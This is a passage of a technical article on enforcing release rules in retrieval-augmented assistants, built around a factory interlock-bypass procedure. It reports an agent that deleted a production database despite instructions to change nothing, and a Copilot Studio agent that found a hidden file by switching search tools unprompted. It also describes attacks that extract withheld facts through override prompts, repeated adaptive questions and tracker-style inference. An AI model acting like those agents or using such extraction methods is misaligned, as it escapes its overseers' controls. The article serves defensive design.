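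In November 2026, Julian Kusenberg and Tomislav Karafilov published a test of what happens when an agent can reach such a site. Heil (2026) describes the set-up in *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn't Stop Your Agents*. Kusenberg and Karafilov turned the feature on for a site with two Word documents and searched for a distinctive keyword, using an account with full access to the files. SharePoint's organisation-wide search and Copilot found nothing. A search from within the site found the file, as Microsoft documents.

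They then put the question to an agent built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, with the site configured as its knowledge source. The agent tried a keyword search, a semantic search and several variations, but found nothing. Without being told to try another tool, it then switched to one that filters files by metadata and listed the site's files by modification date. The hidden document appeared in the list, and the agent analysed it and returned a summary with citations.

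The agent did not violate any permission, because the user could have opened the file directly. Heil calls the feature "a discoverability control, not an authorization boundary", and notes that Microsoft's documentation makes the same distinction. The test covered only two documents in one organisation's installation, and the testers did not try it with a wide group of users. It also does not establish how published agents behave. But a single success shows that an agent can find a hidden file by another route.

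If the factory hid its maintenance site in this way, an agent might still give the interlock passage to an operator who could open the site. Hiding a site, like lowering a passage's similarity score, makes one kind of search less likely to find the text but leaves the text in the permitted set. Heil recommends correcting the permissions and using Microsoft's separate Restricted Access Control feature for sites that must stay closed. Heil also suggests running the same prompt from the accounts of the agent's maker, an ordinary member and a user without access. Kusenberg and Karafilov's account had full access, so testing as a user without access would add the most.

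### What security guidance recommends

OWASP's 2025 entry recommends detailed access controls, databases that check permissions when searching, and strict separation of different groups' data. It also advises companies to label and classify the documents in a collection so that the labels can control access. In one of its example scenarios, a shared database returns one group's embeddings in response to another group's query.

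OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August. The entry on embeddings moved from eighth to ninth place, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an analysis by a security company, describes its scope as unchanged. The lower position does not necessarily mean the risk has shrunk. OWASP bases three-quarters of the ranking on a vote among practitioners and one-quarter on 7,714 recorded incidents, and other risks, such as giving AI systems too much autonomy, rose sharply.

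According to SC Media, the new edition also advises against using the hidden parts of a model's context as the only control on authorisation. An instruction to the writer such as "show maintenance procedures only to technicians" would be such a control, but it can take effect only once the writer already has the procedure.

On 17 November 2026, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)* ("Security recommendations for a generative AI system with contextual enrichment"). The guide covers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of RAG systems, access to outside sources of information, and how systems select and use those sources. ANSSI says it wrote the guide because researchers have published attacks on the components of these systems and attackers already use some of those attacks.

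OWASP's 2025 entry also recommends detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter. To help check permissions, each record should include the person's identity and roles at the time, the rule that applied and the passages the search returned. The factory could then find out whether an operator was able to retrieve the maintenance chapter last Tuesday, even if an administrator has changed the rights since.

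## Why permission to read does not settle what the system may write

In a factory where everyone may read the machine manual, retrieval permissions do not keep the interlock passage out of the operator's search results.

The factory must also decide whether the writer may receive the passage and whether the answer may reproduce its steps. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *PERMIT* that conventional access control governs what a model can access but places few limits on how it uses the text.

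### Three decisions for four people

Suppose four people may all read the manual: the operator, a technician with a current work permit, a technician whose permit has expired, and an auditor who checks whether the factory's procedures follow its own rules. The factory might decide as follows.

| Person | May read the passage | Writer may receive it | Answer may reproduce the steps | What the person gets |
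|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes | No | No | An approved summary: leave the guard alone and call maintenance |
| Technician with a permit | Yes | Yes | Yes | The procedure with its conditions |
| Technician without a permit | Yes | Only with the steps redacted | No | The conditions for the work, and how to renew the permit |
| Auditor | Yes | Yes | No | Findings about the procedure, with page references |

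A system that enforced only reading rights would treat all four alike. Checking job titles as well would still not distinguish between the two technicians, only one of whom is allowed to do the work today.

The auditor's case is the hardest to enforce. The writer needs the whole text to find out whether the procedure requires a second person to sign off, but the auditor doesn't need the steps in the answer. Once the writer has the steps, they stay out of the answer only if the writer omits them or a check on the finished answer catches them. In the operator's case, the factory can avoid that risk by never giving the writer the steps.

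Microsoft 365 Copilot already separates permission to read a document from permission to have the assistant process it. When a company encrypts a document, it can grant users two rights, View and Extract. Copilot can summarise the document for a user who has both, but a user with only View gets a link and has to open the document themselves. Extract covers both what the assistant may take in and what it may pass on, so it could not represent the auditor, for whom those two permissions differ.

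In early 2026, a bug caused Copilot Chat to summarise emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders that organisations had labelled confidential and excluded from AI processing, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*. The bug did not change who had permission to read the emails. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* quotes Microsoft's reply that nobody saw anything they were not already authorised to see, but that Copilot should have excluded the content. Both statements can be true, since the users had written those emails themselves. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, refers to "privacy breaches", which seems too strong if only the people who wrote the emails saw the summaries, though the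 bug still overrode the organisations' decision about processing.

### Attaching a label to each passage

A release rule needs facts about the passage, and the natural time to record them is when the document enters the collection. The label on the interlock passage might state that it:

- contains steps for suspending a safeguard
- applies to machine 7
- covers work that needs a current permit
- has an approved summary that can replace it

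It should also record who set the label and when. A separate rule should determine who gets the steps. If the factory later lets shift supervisors see such steps, it can change one rule instead of relabelling hundreds of passages.

Authors are the best source of labels because they know what a procedure is for and who should carry it out. But whoever wrote a machine supplier's fifteen-year-old manual is unlikely to be available, so someone else has to read and label it. Governments have the same task when they review documents before public release, and *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) describes that manual review as slow and error-prone.

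Fixed rules are a cheaper way to label passages. A program can label every passage under a heading such as "Maintenance mode", or every passage that contains a listed word. A classifier, a model trained on labelled examples, can handle wording that the rules do not cover. It scores each passage, and the factory sets the threshold above which the label applies.

No matter who sets the label, it should refer to a position in the source document as well as to the indexed passage. Engineers often split a collection again to improve retrieval, which replaces the old passages with new ones. If the label refers to the third and fourth paragraphs of a section, for example, the system can apply it to any new passage that overlaps them.

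### Summaries, translations and copies

A summary or translation of the interlock passage can contain the same steps, so it needs the same label. In Word, PowerPoint and Outlook, content that Copilot creates from a labelled document inherits that document's label. Content drawn from several documents gets the label with the highest priority. If Copilot can't apply the label, it doesn't add the content.

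This inheritance has gaps. Microsoft notes that users can replace an inherited label, or remove it where labels are optional. Copilot does not recognise the labels on Teams meetings and chats. A label on a meeting invitation covers the body but not the date or the recipients, and Microsoft warns that Copilot returns those details without the label when asked about them. Similarly, the title of a restricted section in the factory might name the switch involved, even if the label protects the text below it.

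Taking the highest-priority label works when labels form a ladder, from public up to highly confidential. The factory's labels do not. One passage may require an electrical permit and another a pressure permit, and neither outranks the other. A summary of both should carry both requirements:

L(t) = L(s₁) ∪ L(s₂) ∪ … ∪ L(sₙ)

Here L(t) is the set of restrictions on the new text, and the other terms are the restrictions on its sources. The rule is safe but causes restrictions to accumulate. A one-paragraph description of the whole manual would inherit every restriction in it, even if the description contains no steps. Someone therefore needs the authority to clear a label, and the system should record who did so and why.

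Copies are harder to handle because nothing links them to the manual when, for example, a technician pastes the steps into a shift log. The indexing program could compare each new passage with the labelled ones and send close matches to a reviewer. The resemblance that causes trouble in retrieval is useful here, and with a multilingual embedding model the comparison can catch translations too. Because embeddings handle negation poorly, it would also flag warnings against the procedure, so the reviewer should confirm each match.

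### What makes a text a procedure

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) define a procedure as a sequence of actions directed at a goal. They extracted 351,162 procedures from 980,000 web pages. A language model found a goal and an ordered list of steps on each page, and a filter then removed anything with fewer than five steps or more than 15. That filter suited their purpose of testing how well models write instructions, but a factory should not copy it, because suspending a safeguard might take only two steps.

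A reader may need more than the right actions in the right order to carry out a procedure. Chang and colleagues marked a set of instructions as failing if an omission or error would prevent the reader from reaching the goal. One model's recipe for glazed nuts listed plausible actions but failed because it left out the cooking times, the heat settings and whether the lid should be on, which made it hard to carry out reliably. Quantities and settings can therefore turn a general description into usable instructions.

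Deleting the numbers from a procedure doesn't necessarily make it safe, because an experienced reader can supply some of them. *WildSEEK* (2026), a set of criteria for judging models' answers, is stricter. It accepts an answer that explains what something does or discusses its risks, if a person with bad intentions would still have to work out all the key steps. It rejects partial recipes that name specific methods precisely enough to narrow the search substantially, and it gives no credit for adding "use responsibly".

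Programs that look for procedures in text rely on clues such as imperative verbs and words like "then" and "after". Documents used in factories can lack these clues. *Procedural Knowledge Extraction from Industrial Troubleshooting Guides Using Vision Language Models* (2026) notes that industrial troubleshooting guides often put the logic in a diagram, with only brief labels in the boxes. A program that reads only the words could pass such a page as harmless, even though the model writing the answer could follow the arrows if it accepts images.

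### Documents that mix explanation, warnings and steps

A page of a manual may explain why an interlock exists, warn against suspending it and then describe how to suspend it. One approach is to label the page by whatever makes up most of it. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) did this with replies giving technical advice to victims of abuse that involves technology. It labelled a reply "actionable" if most of its relevant guidance was specific enough to carry out, and "informative" if most of it recommended something without enough detail. A panel of three models applied these labels with an F1 score of 0.81. The majority rule is reasonable for judging a reply as a whole, but a release rule based on it would let through a long explanation that contains one precise step.

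The opposite approach is to flag a document if any part of it looks prohibited. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this when they removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data. Suppose one of a document's 20 passages scores 0.9 for being a prohibited procedure and the others score 0.05. The average is only about 0.09, but a rule based on the highest score catches the document.

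Withholding a whole document whenever one passage is flagged also multiplies false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless passages, and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one passage in 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of harmless 20-passage documents. Withholding a third of harmless manuals would make the assistant much less useful. Labelling passages separately limits each error to one passage.

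Finer labels can help further. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to stop models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving their knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, removing only the medical tokens from the training data preserved more of their knowledge of biology than removing whole documents. The experiment concerned training, but the same reasoning applies to retrieval, because filtering parts of a mixed document removes less harmless text than filtering all of it.

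Redaction has to work on phrases rather than single words, because a word such as "virus" could belong to medicine or to computing. Rathi and Radford wanted their classifier to mark all of "insert the catheter", not just "catheter". The factory would likewise redact a complete step, including its setting, and leave the explanation around it.

### How accurately classifiers label documents

The following tests did not use machine manuals, but they show what to expect. Rathi and Radford's classifiers reached F1 scores of 0.941 for medical documents and 0.894 for medical tokens. *DETER* (2026), which also uses medicine as a stand-in, reports an F1 score of 0.78 for documents. Its classifier still ranked documents well, scoring a randomly chosen medical document above a randomly chosen non-medical one 98% of the time.

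A classifier's errors depend heavily on its threshold. *DETER* used a high threshold because wrongly selected documents would have trained the model to perform badly on ordinary text. At that setting, 94% of the documents the classifier selected were medical, but it found only 51% of the medical documents. If a factory's collection contained 200 prohibited passages, a classifier that found the same share would miss 98 of them.

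O'Brien and colleagues made the opposite choice. Their first filter was a list of 6,178 terms, and it caught 98% of the documents they wanted to remove. Only 58% of the documents it flagged belonged in that group, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 53% of the other documents in the test. That share fell to 44% in a harder test, but some drop was inevitable because the test added web pages the list had already flagged.

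The word list's errors are easier for the factory to manage because a person can check the flagged passages, at least once. Suppose 1,000 passages concern guards and interlocks and 200 of them are prohibited. At the same rates, a word list would flag about 196 of the prohibited passages and about 425 of the harmless ones. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 52 hours to check them. O'Brien and colleagues could not do that with more than 400 million web pages, so they passed the flagged documents to a second classifier.

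Published scores may also overstate how well a classifier works. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (2026) used leaked diplomatic cables and found that models could rely on classification markings left in the text. With the markings removed, the best model was 89.14% accurate. If the factory's training examples all carry a "maintenance only" header, its classifier may learn to rely on the header and miss the same steps in a shift log without that header.

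Artificial test documents cause a similar problem. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers that detect information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on model-written documents. A large prompted model scored best, with an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller trained model scored 0.94. When the researchers filtered real training data, adding the large model as a second step worked less well than using the small one alone. They suggest that the real documents differed from the artificial ones, and that a prompt may not capture a subtle definition of harm as well as labelled examples do.

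Small models also have a practical advantage, since a company can run them on its own computers. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports 95.0% accuracy in sorting documents into categories on a machine with 32 GB of memory, and notes that sending sensitive documents to an outside service for classification creates the exposure a company wants to avoid. The factory could not judge a model by accuracy alone, though, because if 1% of its passages are prohibited, a program that labels no passage as prohibited is 99% accurate.

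### Redaction, substitution and referral

The system can redact only the steps from a labelled passage and give the writer the rest, including the purpose of the interlock, the warnings and the conditions for the work. This suits the technician without a permit, who needs to know what the job requires. Redaction can miss useful details, because a warning may mention a setting. It also leaves an obvious gap, which the writer may fill from general knowledge.

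Substitution replaces the passage with a short text that a responsible person has approved. For the operator, the text might say that the guard may be stopping the line for a good reason, that only authorised staff may work on the interlock, and how to reach them. This gives the writer something accurate to use, and it can leave out technical details that an automatic summary might keep. But approved summaries take time to write, and each should expire when its source changes, or the assistant will give outdated advice that the factory has approved.

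Referral sends the person to the controlled document, the official copy that the factory keeps up to date. Copilot does this when a user lacks the Extract right. The reader sees the current version of the steps with the surrounding warnings. Referral works well for the auditor but badly for the operator, who would get a direct link to the bypass procedure. The system should refer the operator to the maintenance desk instead.

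All three methods can leave the original in the index and change only what the writer receives, so the technician with a permit can still have the full procedure. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG. In *SoK*, they call the retrieval stage a possible "balance point", because protecting text there avoids the loss of usefulness that comes from altering the database. They also found that researchers have paid much more attention to redacting personal data than to keeping information from unauthorised people inside an organisation. The factory's problem is even further from the usual research, because its operator is authorised to read the text.

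### If the person could read the manual anyway

A critic could reasonably object that if the operator may take the manual off the shelf, withholding the steps protects nothing and makes the assistant look foolish. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that models that search the web probably add little danger where a person could use the same search tool directly.

But the answer is not equivalent to the manual, because it may omit the manual's warnings and permit requirement. An operator who reads only the answer could learn how to suspend the interlock without learning that the work first requires isolation from the power supply.

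The assistant can also combine documents. The manual may describe the procedure for an older model, a modification record may list what has changed, and a shift log may mention a part that sticks. Permission to read each one doesn't imply that anyone has approved the instructions that result from combining them. Finding and combining them by hand takes time and some expertise, which the assistant makes unnecessary.

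The factory judged the manual suitable for people who open it at the machine, but someone can forward an answer to a group chat or a new employee's phone without its label. The operator also asked why the line keeps stopping, not how to defeat a guard. Someone who looks up the procedure has already decided to consider it. The assistant would be suggesting it during a fault, when safety professionals say people are most likely to defeat safeguards.

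These replies justify withholding the steps from someone in a hurry. They are much weaker reasons for withholding them from an operator who is determined to bypass the guard and knows where the manual is. If the factory worries about that operator, it should restrict the manual or fix whatever makes the guard a nuisance. No one seems to have published a measurement of whether withholding the steps changes how often people defeat guards, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

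### The warnings and the work that withholding blocks

The other complaint is that withholding information can make people less safe. Removing the interlock passage also removes its warning, and a technician who can't get an answer may improvise. In a small example from Microsoft's software, a label setting that stops connected services from analysing a document's content also disables suggested replies, text predictions and, in classic Outlook, a check that warns users before they send sensitive data (Office 365 for IT Pros, *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services*, 2026). Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025), in *ACCESS DENIED INC*, similarly caution that simple filtering by clearance level can cause problems for both performance and privacy.

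Substitutes solve most of the first problem, because the approved summary gives the operator the warning regardless of the warning's similarity score. Rules based on role and permit solve much of the second, because the technician authorized to do the work gets the full text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI providers, in which a model could consult a database of knowledge with both good and harmful uses only when dealing with trusted users.

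Diagnosing a faulty interlock may require the same facts as suspending it. If so, no redaction can help the expired-permit technician diagnose the fault without revealing something about how to suspend the interlock. Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its work on separating dual-use capabilities inside a model, where some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. The factory also has to pay for reviewing labels and updating summaries, and some labels will be wrong.

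Delays will mostly affect people with a good reason to ask. If a technician gets a permit at two in the morning and nobody enters it in the system until eight, the assistant will withhold the steps until then. The technician can still open the manual, which makes the delay tolerable, but only if the assistant says plainly that it is withholding the steps and tells the technician where to find them.

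## Checking passages before they reach the writer

The factory's decisions about the operator, the technicians and the auditor take effect only through the release check, a program that runs between the retriever and the writer. It applies the release rules to every passage the retriever returns and sends the writer only what those rules allow.

### The release check in pseudocode

The check takes four inputs: the candidates (the best-scoring passages in the person's permitted set), the person's signed-in account, their task, and the history of what the system has already released to them. The task comes from the factory's records, such as a work order or permit, and never from the question.

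```
RELEASE(candidates, person, task, history)
  kept = empty list
  for each passage in candidates:
    try:
      if person may not read passage now:  go to next passage
      if passage has no label:             go to next passage
      action = RULES[label, person's role and permits, task]
      if action is "pass":     add passage to kept
      if action is "redact":   add passage without its steps
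      if action is "replace":  add its approved summary
    on any error:              go to next passage
  if kept and history together complete a procedure
     that this person may not receive:
    kept = approved summaries only
  record person, task, passages, actions and versions
  send kept to the writer
```

The search has already applied the retrieval permissions, but the index may be using last night's copy of them, so the system looks them up again on the file server. Checking every passage in the collection this way would be slow, but checking about 20 candidates is quick. The second lookup can't replace the filter in the search, though. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of RAG protection, cites a test in which systems that searched first and checked permissions afterwards still exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries.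 The survey does not specify whether that text reached the language model or only the filtering program, so the figure is more useful as a reason to filter early than as a measure of exposure.

The program excludes a passage if a label is missing, an error occurs, or it does not recognise an action. If the final set check or the record fails, the program sends nothing. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call this principle fail-safe defaults, meaning that a system should require a reason to grant access instead of a reason to deny it. People also notice wrongly excluded passages much sooner than wrongly included ones, because a technician who can't get a passage will complain, but an operator who gets one by mistake may not know that anything went wrong.

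This default works only if harmless passages are labeled too. Otherwise, the program can't distinguish passages that have been cleared from those nobody has reviewed.

*ContextNest* (2026) points out that the basic RAG design has no way to track which document versions informed an answer, so a separate layer has to do it. The release check is a good place to record this because every passage goes through it. The record should include the versions of the passage, the label and the rule, but not the passage's text, which would create another copy to protect.

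### The same question from the operator and the technician

Suppose the operator and a technician with a current permit both type that the guard keeps stopping the line. Both are allowed to read the manual, so the retriever returns the same four passages to each in the same order.

| Passage | Label | Operator | Technician with a permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass procedure | Steps for suspending a safeguard; machine 7; permit required | Replace with approved summary | Pass |
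| Fault codes | Reviewed, no restriction | Pass | Pass |
| Warning against bypassing | Reviewed, no restriction | Pass | Pass |
| Reporting a fault | Reviewed, no restriction | Pass | Pass |

The program finds no permit for the operator, so it replaces the procedure with the approved summary, regardless of the procedure's score of 0.96. The writer then has the fault codes, the warning, the reporting instructions and the summary, which are enough for a useful answer.

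For the technician, the program finds a permit for machine 7 that is valid today, so it passes the procedure on to the writer. If the permit had expired an hour ago, the program would return "redact". It would also return "redact" if the permit were for machine 5, because the rule depends on the job rather than the technician's trade.

The check on the whole set can also require that certain passages be included. If the set contains the procedure, the factory can require the warning too, whatever its similarity score. Without this rule, the technician in the earlier example would receive the steps alone if the retriever returned only the best match.

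### The reference monitor

The release check follows an old idea in computer security. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the conclusions of a panel that advised the US Air Force on sharing one computer among people with different security clearances. The panel's main concern was a malicious user with a legitimate account, because the usual defences only kept outsiders away. It recommended a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

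- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The first requirement is necessary because a check that users can alter protects nothing. The second means that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other two requirements itself. The third makes it possible to verify the other two.

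Anderson used them to explain why Honeywell's GCOS III, an operating system of the time, was insecure. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this limit whenever the operating system did work on the program's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor instead, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely.

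A language model falls much further short of the third requirement, because nobody can inspect billions of parameters and establish what the model will do with every question. The release check can meet this requirement because it is mostly a table. With six roles, two permit states and ten kinds of label, the table has 120 entries for each type of task. A safety engineer can read every entry, and a test program can try them all.

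Testing a system by attacking it gives weaker assurance. The Air Force had used "tiger teams" that tried to break into systems, and Anderson argued that a team's failure showed only that the system's security was unknown. Likewise, if a hundred clever questions fail to extract the interlock procedure, another might still succeed.

A reference monitor enforces a list but doesn't check that the list is right. If somebody has labelled the interlock passage as harmless, even a flawless check will pass it to the operator every time. Anderson's concept also depends on the system having identified the user correctly. An operator at a terminal where a technician is still signed in would get any passage the technician is allowed to see.

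### Checks that rely on a model

Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, distinguishes hard enforcement, which is deterministic and often comes with guarantees, from soft enforcement, which relies on a model and can't guarantee success. Some policies, such as preventing flattery, are too vague for anything but soft enforcement. The policy "No steps for suspending a safeguard without a permit" is only partly vague, because deciding whether a passage contains such steps takes judgement but checking for a permit does not. The factory can therefore use people and classifiers to label passages in advance, leaving only the lookup for when somebody asks a question.

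The available comparisons favour this division. Liu and colleagues describe an AI-driven role filter with an F1 score of 0.89 on 389 queries, below the 0.93 to 0.94 of a simple static filter. Another filter, for confidential company information, found only 74.35% of what it should have when the question did not name the project. Moving a permission rule into the database reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. That result depended on clean metadata, and zero leaks in 1,000 queries is compatible with a true leak rate of up to about 0.3%.

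A model can help check passages if fixed rules limit it. In *Policy-Aware Generative AI for Safe, Auditable Data Access Governance*, Al Mandalawi, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge requests for data. The model read the written policies and the metadata but not the data itself, so it couldn't leak the data in its explanations. It made the right decision in 10 of 14 cases. With fixed gates at the start and denial as the default, it was right in 13 and no longer approved any request that the policies required it to deny. Fourteen cases are too few to estimate an error rate.

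Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *SD-RAG*, tested using a model to redact retrieved text before it reaches the writer. Their system stores rules in plain language, such as "hide the names of patients". A second model applies the rules to the text without seeing the user's question, and the writer receives only the result. They compared this with giving the writer the full text and the rules together. The privacy score below is the average share of relevant rules that were followed in each answer, and completeness measures how much of the permitted information the answer contained.

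| Method | Privacy | Completeness | Privacy when the question tells the model to ignore its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer gets full text and rules | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Second model rephrases the text first | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Second model replaces sensitive phrases first | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Redacting first was clearly better, especially against a hostile question. But even the best method broke about one relevant rule in six. The test used small models and short artificial articles, so larger models might do better.

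*SD-RAG* has a more basic weakness in how it connects rules to passages. It attaches each rule to the passages with the most similar embeddings (50 of them in one experiment) and later applies only the best-matching rules. Similarity again determines what the writer sees, and a rule that ranks too low never takes effect. The factory can avoid this by attaching labels directly to the relevant paragraphs.

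### A writer without search credentials

The system must always invoke the check, so the rest of the design must prevent the writer from obtaining passages any other way.

Al Masoud and colleagues state that if a model's output goes directly to an untrusted person, the model's context should not contain both unfiltered text from the database and unfiltered text from that person. The writer's context has to include the user's question, so it should never include unfiltered search results.

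The writer therefore should not hold the credentials for the search. A search agent can still write its own queries, but it passes them to a separate program, which attaches the signed-in person's identity, runs the search and sends the results to the release check. The agent receives only what the check returns. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) includes a related requirement that any program running on a user's behalf, including the operating system, be limited to what that user may access.

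Baracaldo describes a coding agent that had more access than its task required and deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions to change nothing. Baracaldo attributes this to relying on an instruction where the system needed access control. With read-only credentials, the agent could not have deleted anything, even if it misjudged the task.

Requests to open a document by number also have to go through the check. A designer can replace document numbers in the context with temporary names such as "source 1". After the writer finishes, another program confirms that the reader may open each source and then turns its name into a link.

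Other channels are easier to overlook:

- **Tools.** A search tool may return a preview of each result, or an error message that quotes the passage it could not process. A tool that runs code on the same server might read the index files directly.
- **Memory.** Some assistants save notes for later conversations. If the assistant summarises its help for the technician and the operator's conversation can draw on that note, the steps get through without a search. Saved notes need labels and should go through the check whenever the assistant loads them.
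- **Logs.** Developers often log complete search results to diagnose problems. An agent that can read those logs has access to everything the check removed.

Anderson thought a secure query system was feasible even on the insecure machines of 1972, provided that the system checked every reference to the database and users could only make queries. Somebody might still plant a hidden way around the controls in the underlying software. The restriction on users is a good test for a search agent. An agent passes if it can only submit queries but fails if it has a command line on the server that holds the index, and the release check can't make up for that access.

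### Procedures assembled from harmless parts

Labelling each passage separately can't prevent the writer from combining several harmless ones into the interlock procedure. A collection of 20,000 passages contains about 1.3 trillion possible groups of three, too many to review in advance.

Database security researchers divide the difficulty into two problems. In aggregation, a collection of records is more sensitive than any single record in it. In inference, a person works out a protected fact from answers they are allowed to have. Suppose a database gives the total salary of any group of five or more people but never an individual's salary. Someone can ask for the total for a 20-person department, then for the total without the manager, and subtract to get the manager's salary. Researchers call this a tracker attack. Raising the minimum group size does not prevent it as long as both groups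 still meet the minimum.

Aggregation is easier to control when the factory knows which procedures it wants to protect. It can divide each procedure into its essential parts and record in a passage's label which parts the passage contains. If P is the set of parts that make up a prohibited procedure, S the passages about to go to the writer and H the passages already released to the person, the check blocks the release when

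P ⊆ parts(S) ∪ parts(H)

that is, when the new and old passages together contain every part. Suppose the interlock procedure has parts A, B and C. The operator's first question retrieves a passage with part A, the second a passage with B and the third a passage with C. A check on each set alone would allow all three, whereas a check that includes the history withholds the last passage.

The check needs to test only the complete set of passages, because if any smaller group contains the whole procedure, so does the complete set. The factory could also reject sets that are missing only one part of the procedure, since the writer might supply that part from its general knowledge.

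This method misses parts that nobody labelled and procedures that nobody thought to protect. It also can't stop two operators from each asking for half of a procedure and comparing answers. If the history covers only one conversation, the operator can start another. Keeping each person's history for several months prevents this, but an operator who asks many legitimate questions may eventually receive every part except one and then lose access to an ordinary fault-code page. Long histories also make the assistant a tool for monitoring staff. A history that lasts for one shift seems a reasonable compromise, although no published test supports that length.

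Inference is harder still because the person asking also contributes information. Al Masoud and colleagues give the example of a police database with a rule to hide the names of people who committed minor offences. Someone asks what offence John Doe committed, and the system replies that a man did not pay for his parking spot. The answer reveals Doe's offence without naming him because the question already contained his name. An operator in the factory could similarly describe a guess and ask whether it is right. Each yes or no can halve the number of possibilities, so four answers can identify one setting out of 16. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists rate limits among the safeguards for RAG systems. They would slow this kind of questioning, but most would still allow four questions.

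Repeated questioning can extract facts even when a filter blocks copying. In a test by Liu and colleagues, a filter deleted any sequence of eight tokens (words or word pieces) that matched a protected source. Word-for-word copying of 20-token passages fell to zero, but a program that could ask three questions and adapt to the replies still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B. The filter worked on finished answers, so the model still had the facts in its context. A release check that removes the passage also removes the facts, so repeated questioning can recover less.

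Few researchers have studied defences that work across several questions. Xu and colleagues classified 31 of 64 attack papers as describing attacks on unknown future questions or on records that an attacker explores step by step. They classified only 2 of 56 defence papers as describing protection against such attacks. One of the two, SEAL-Tag, tracks evidence across a series of queries to limit what Xu and colleagues call "mosaic disclosure". In Liu and colleagues' survey, only 11 of the 118 studies let the attacker ask several questions and adapt to the answers, and only 16 considered a user who, like the operator, was authorised to use the system.

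### What an empty result reveals

When the check removes every candidate, the wording of the system's reply can disclose information. For example, "You may not see this document" confirms that the document exists. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that exploit this kind of clue by asking questions whose answers depend on whether a particular document is in the collection.

The right reply depends on which rule excluded the passage. If the person has no right to read it, the system should respond exactly as it would if the passage did not exist. Websites often do this by returning "not found" for a private page. An operator who asks whether a named colleague has had an accident should get the same reply whether or not a confidential report exists.

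A system may reveal that it withheld a passage even if it words its replies the same way when it withholds nothing. If it calls a second model only when it has something to redact, a slower reply reveals that it found something. An answer that cites sources 1, 2 and 4 reveals that the system dropped source 3. Filtering by permission before the search prevents most of these clues, because the forbidden passage never becomes a candidate.

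Under release rules, the system should instead acknowledge that a passage exists, because the person is allowed to read it. Mentioning the interlock section reveals nothing that the operator could not find in the manual. A false "nothing found" could lead the operator to conclude that the factory has no procedure and improvise, and a technician whose permit is missing from the system might waste time looking for another document. A suitable reply would say that the manual has a section on this interlock and then give the same advice as the approved summary.

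The reply should give the reason for withholding the section without hinting at its contents. For example, when the check stops the last part of a procedure, the reply should not reveal which part is missing, because the operator would then know what to look for elsewhere.

If the check removes every passage, a fixed reply from the check is safer than one composed by the writer, which can still answer from its training. The writer may also say that the documents do not cover the subject, as models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* often did when their articles lacked the answer. That was true in those tests, but it would be false when the check has removed a passage on the subject.

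### How much the check reduces reproduction

Results from *RAG-Safety-Bench* make it possible to estimate the benefit. Let m be the share of prohibited passages that the check misses. When it misses one, the writer has the answer in its context. When it catches one, the writer has only other passages on the same topic. Therefore

reproduction = m × (rate with answer present) + (1 − m) × (rate with on-topic passages)

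If the check misses one in ten, the result is 0.1 × 41.3% + 0.9 × 4.3% = 8.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.1 × 82.9% + 0.9 × 17.3% = 23.9% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The table shows the same calculation for all five models. The 2% and 49% columns use the miss rates of the long word list and the high-threshold classifier from the earlier comparison of labelling methods.

| Model | No passages | Perfect check | Misses 2% | Misses 10% | Misses 49% | No check |
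|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 4.3% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 12.7% | 13.3% | 15.5% | 26.6% | 41.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 41.1% | 74.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 17.3% | 18.6% | 23.9% | 49.4% | 82.9% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 18.8% | 20.2% | 26.0% | 54.0% | 90.7% |

A check that misses one prohibited passage in ten would reduce reproduction by about 81% for Llama and 71% for Qwen. Both models would still reproduce more than they do without passages. Llama would fall below its no-passage rate if the check missed fewer than about 5.7% of prohibited passages. Qwen and Phi would stay above their no-passage rates even with a perfect check, because on-topic articles alone make them reproduce more.

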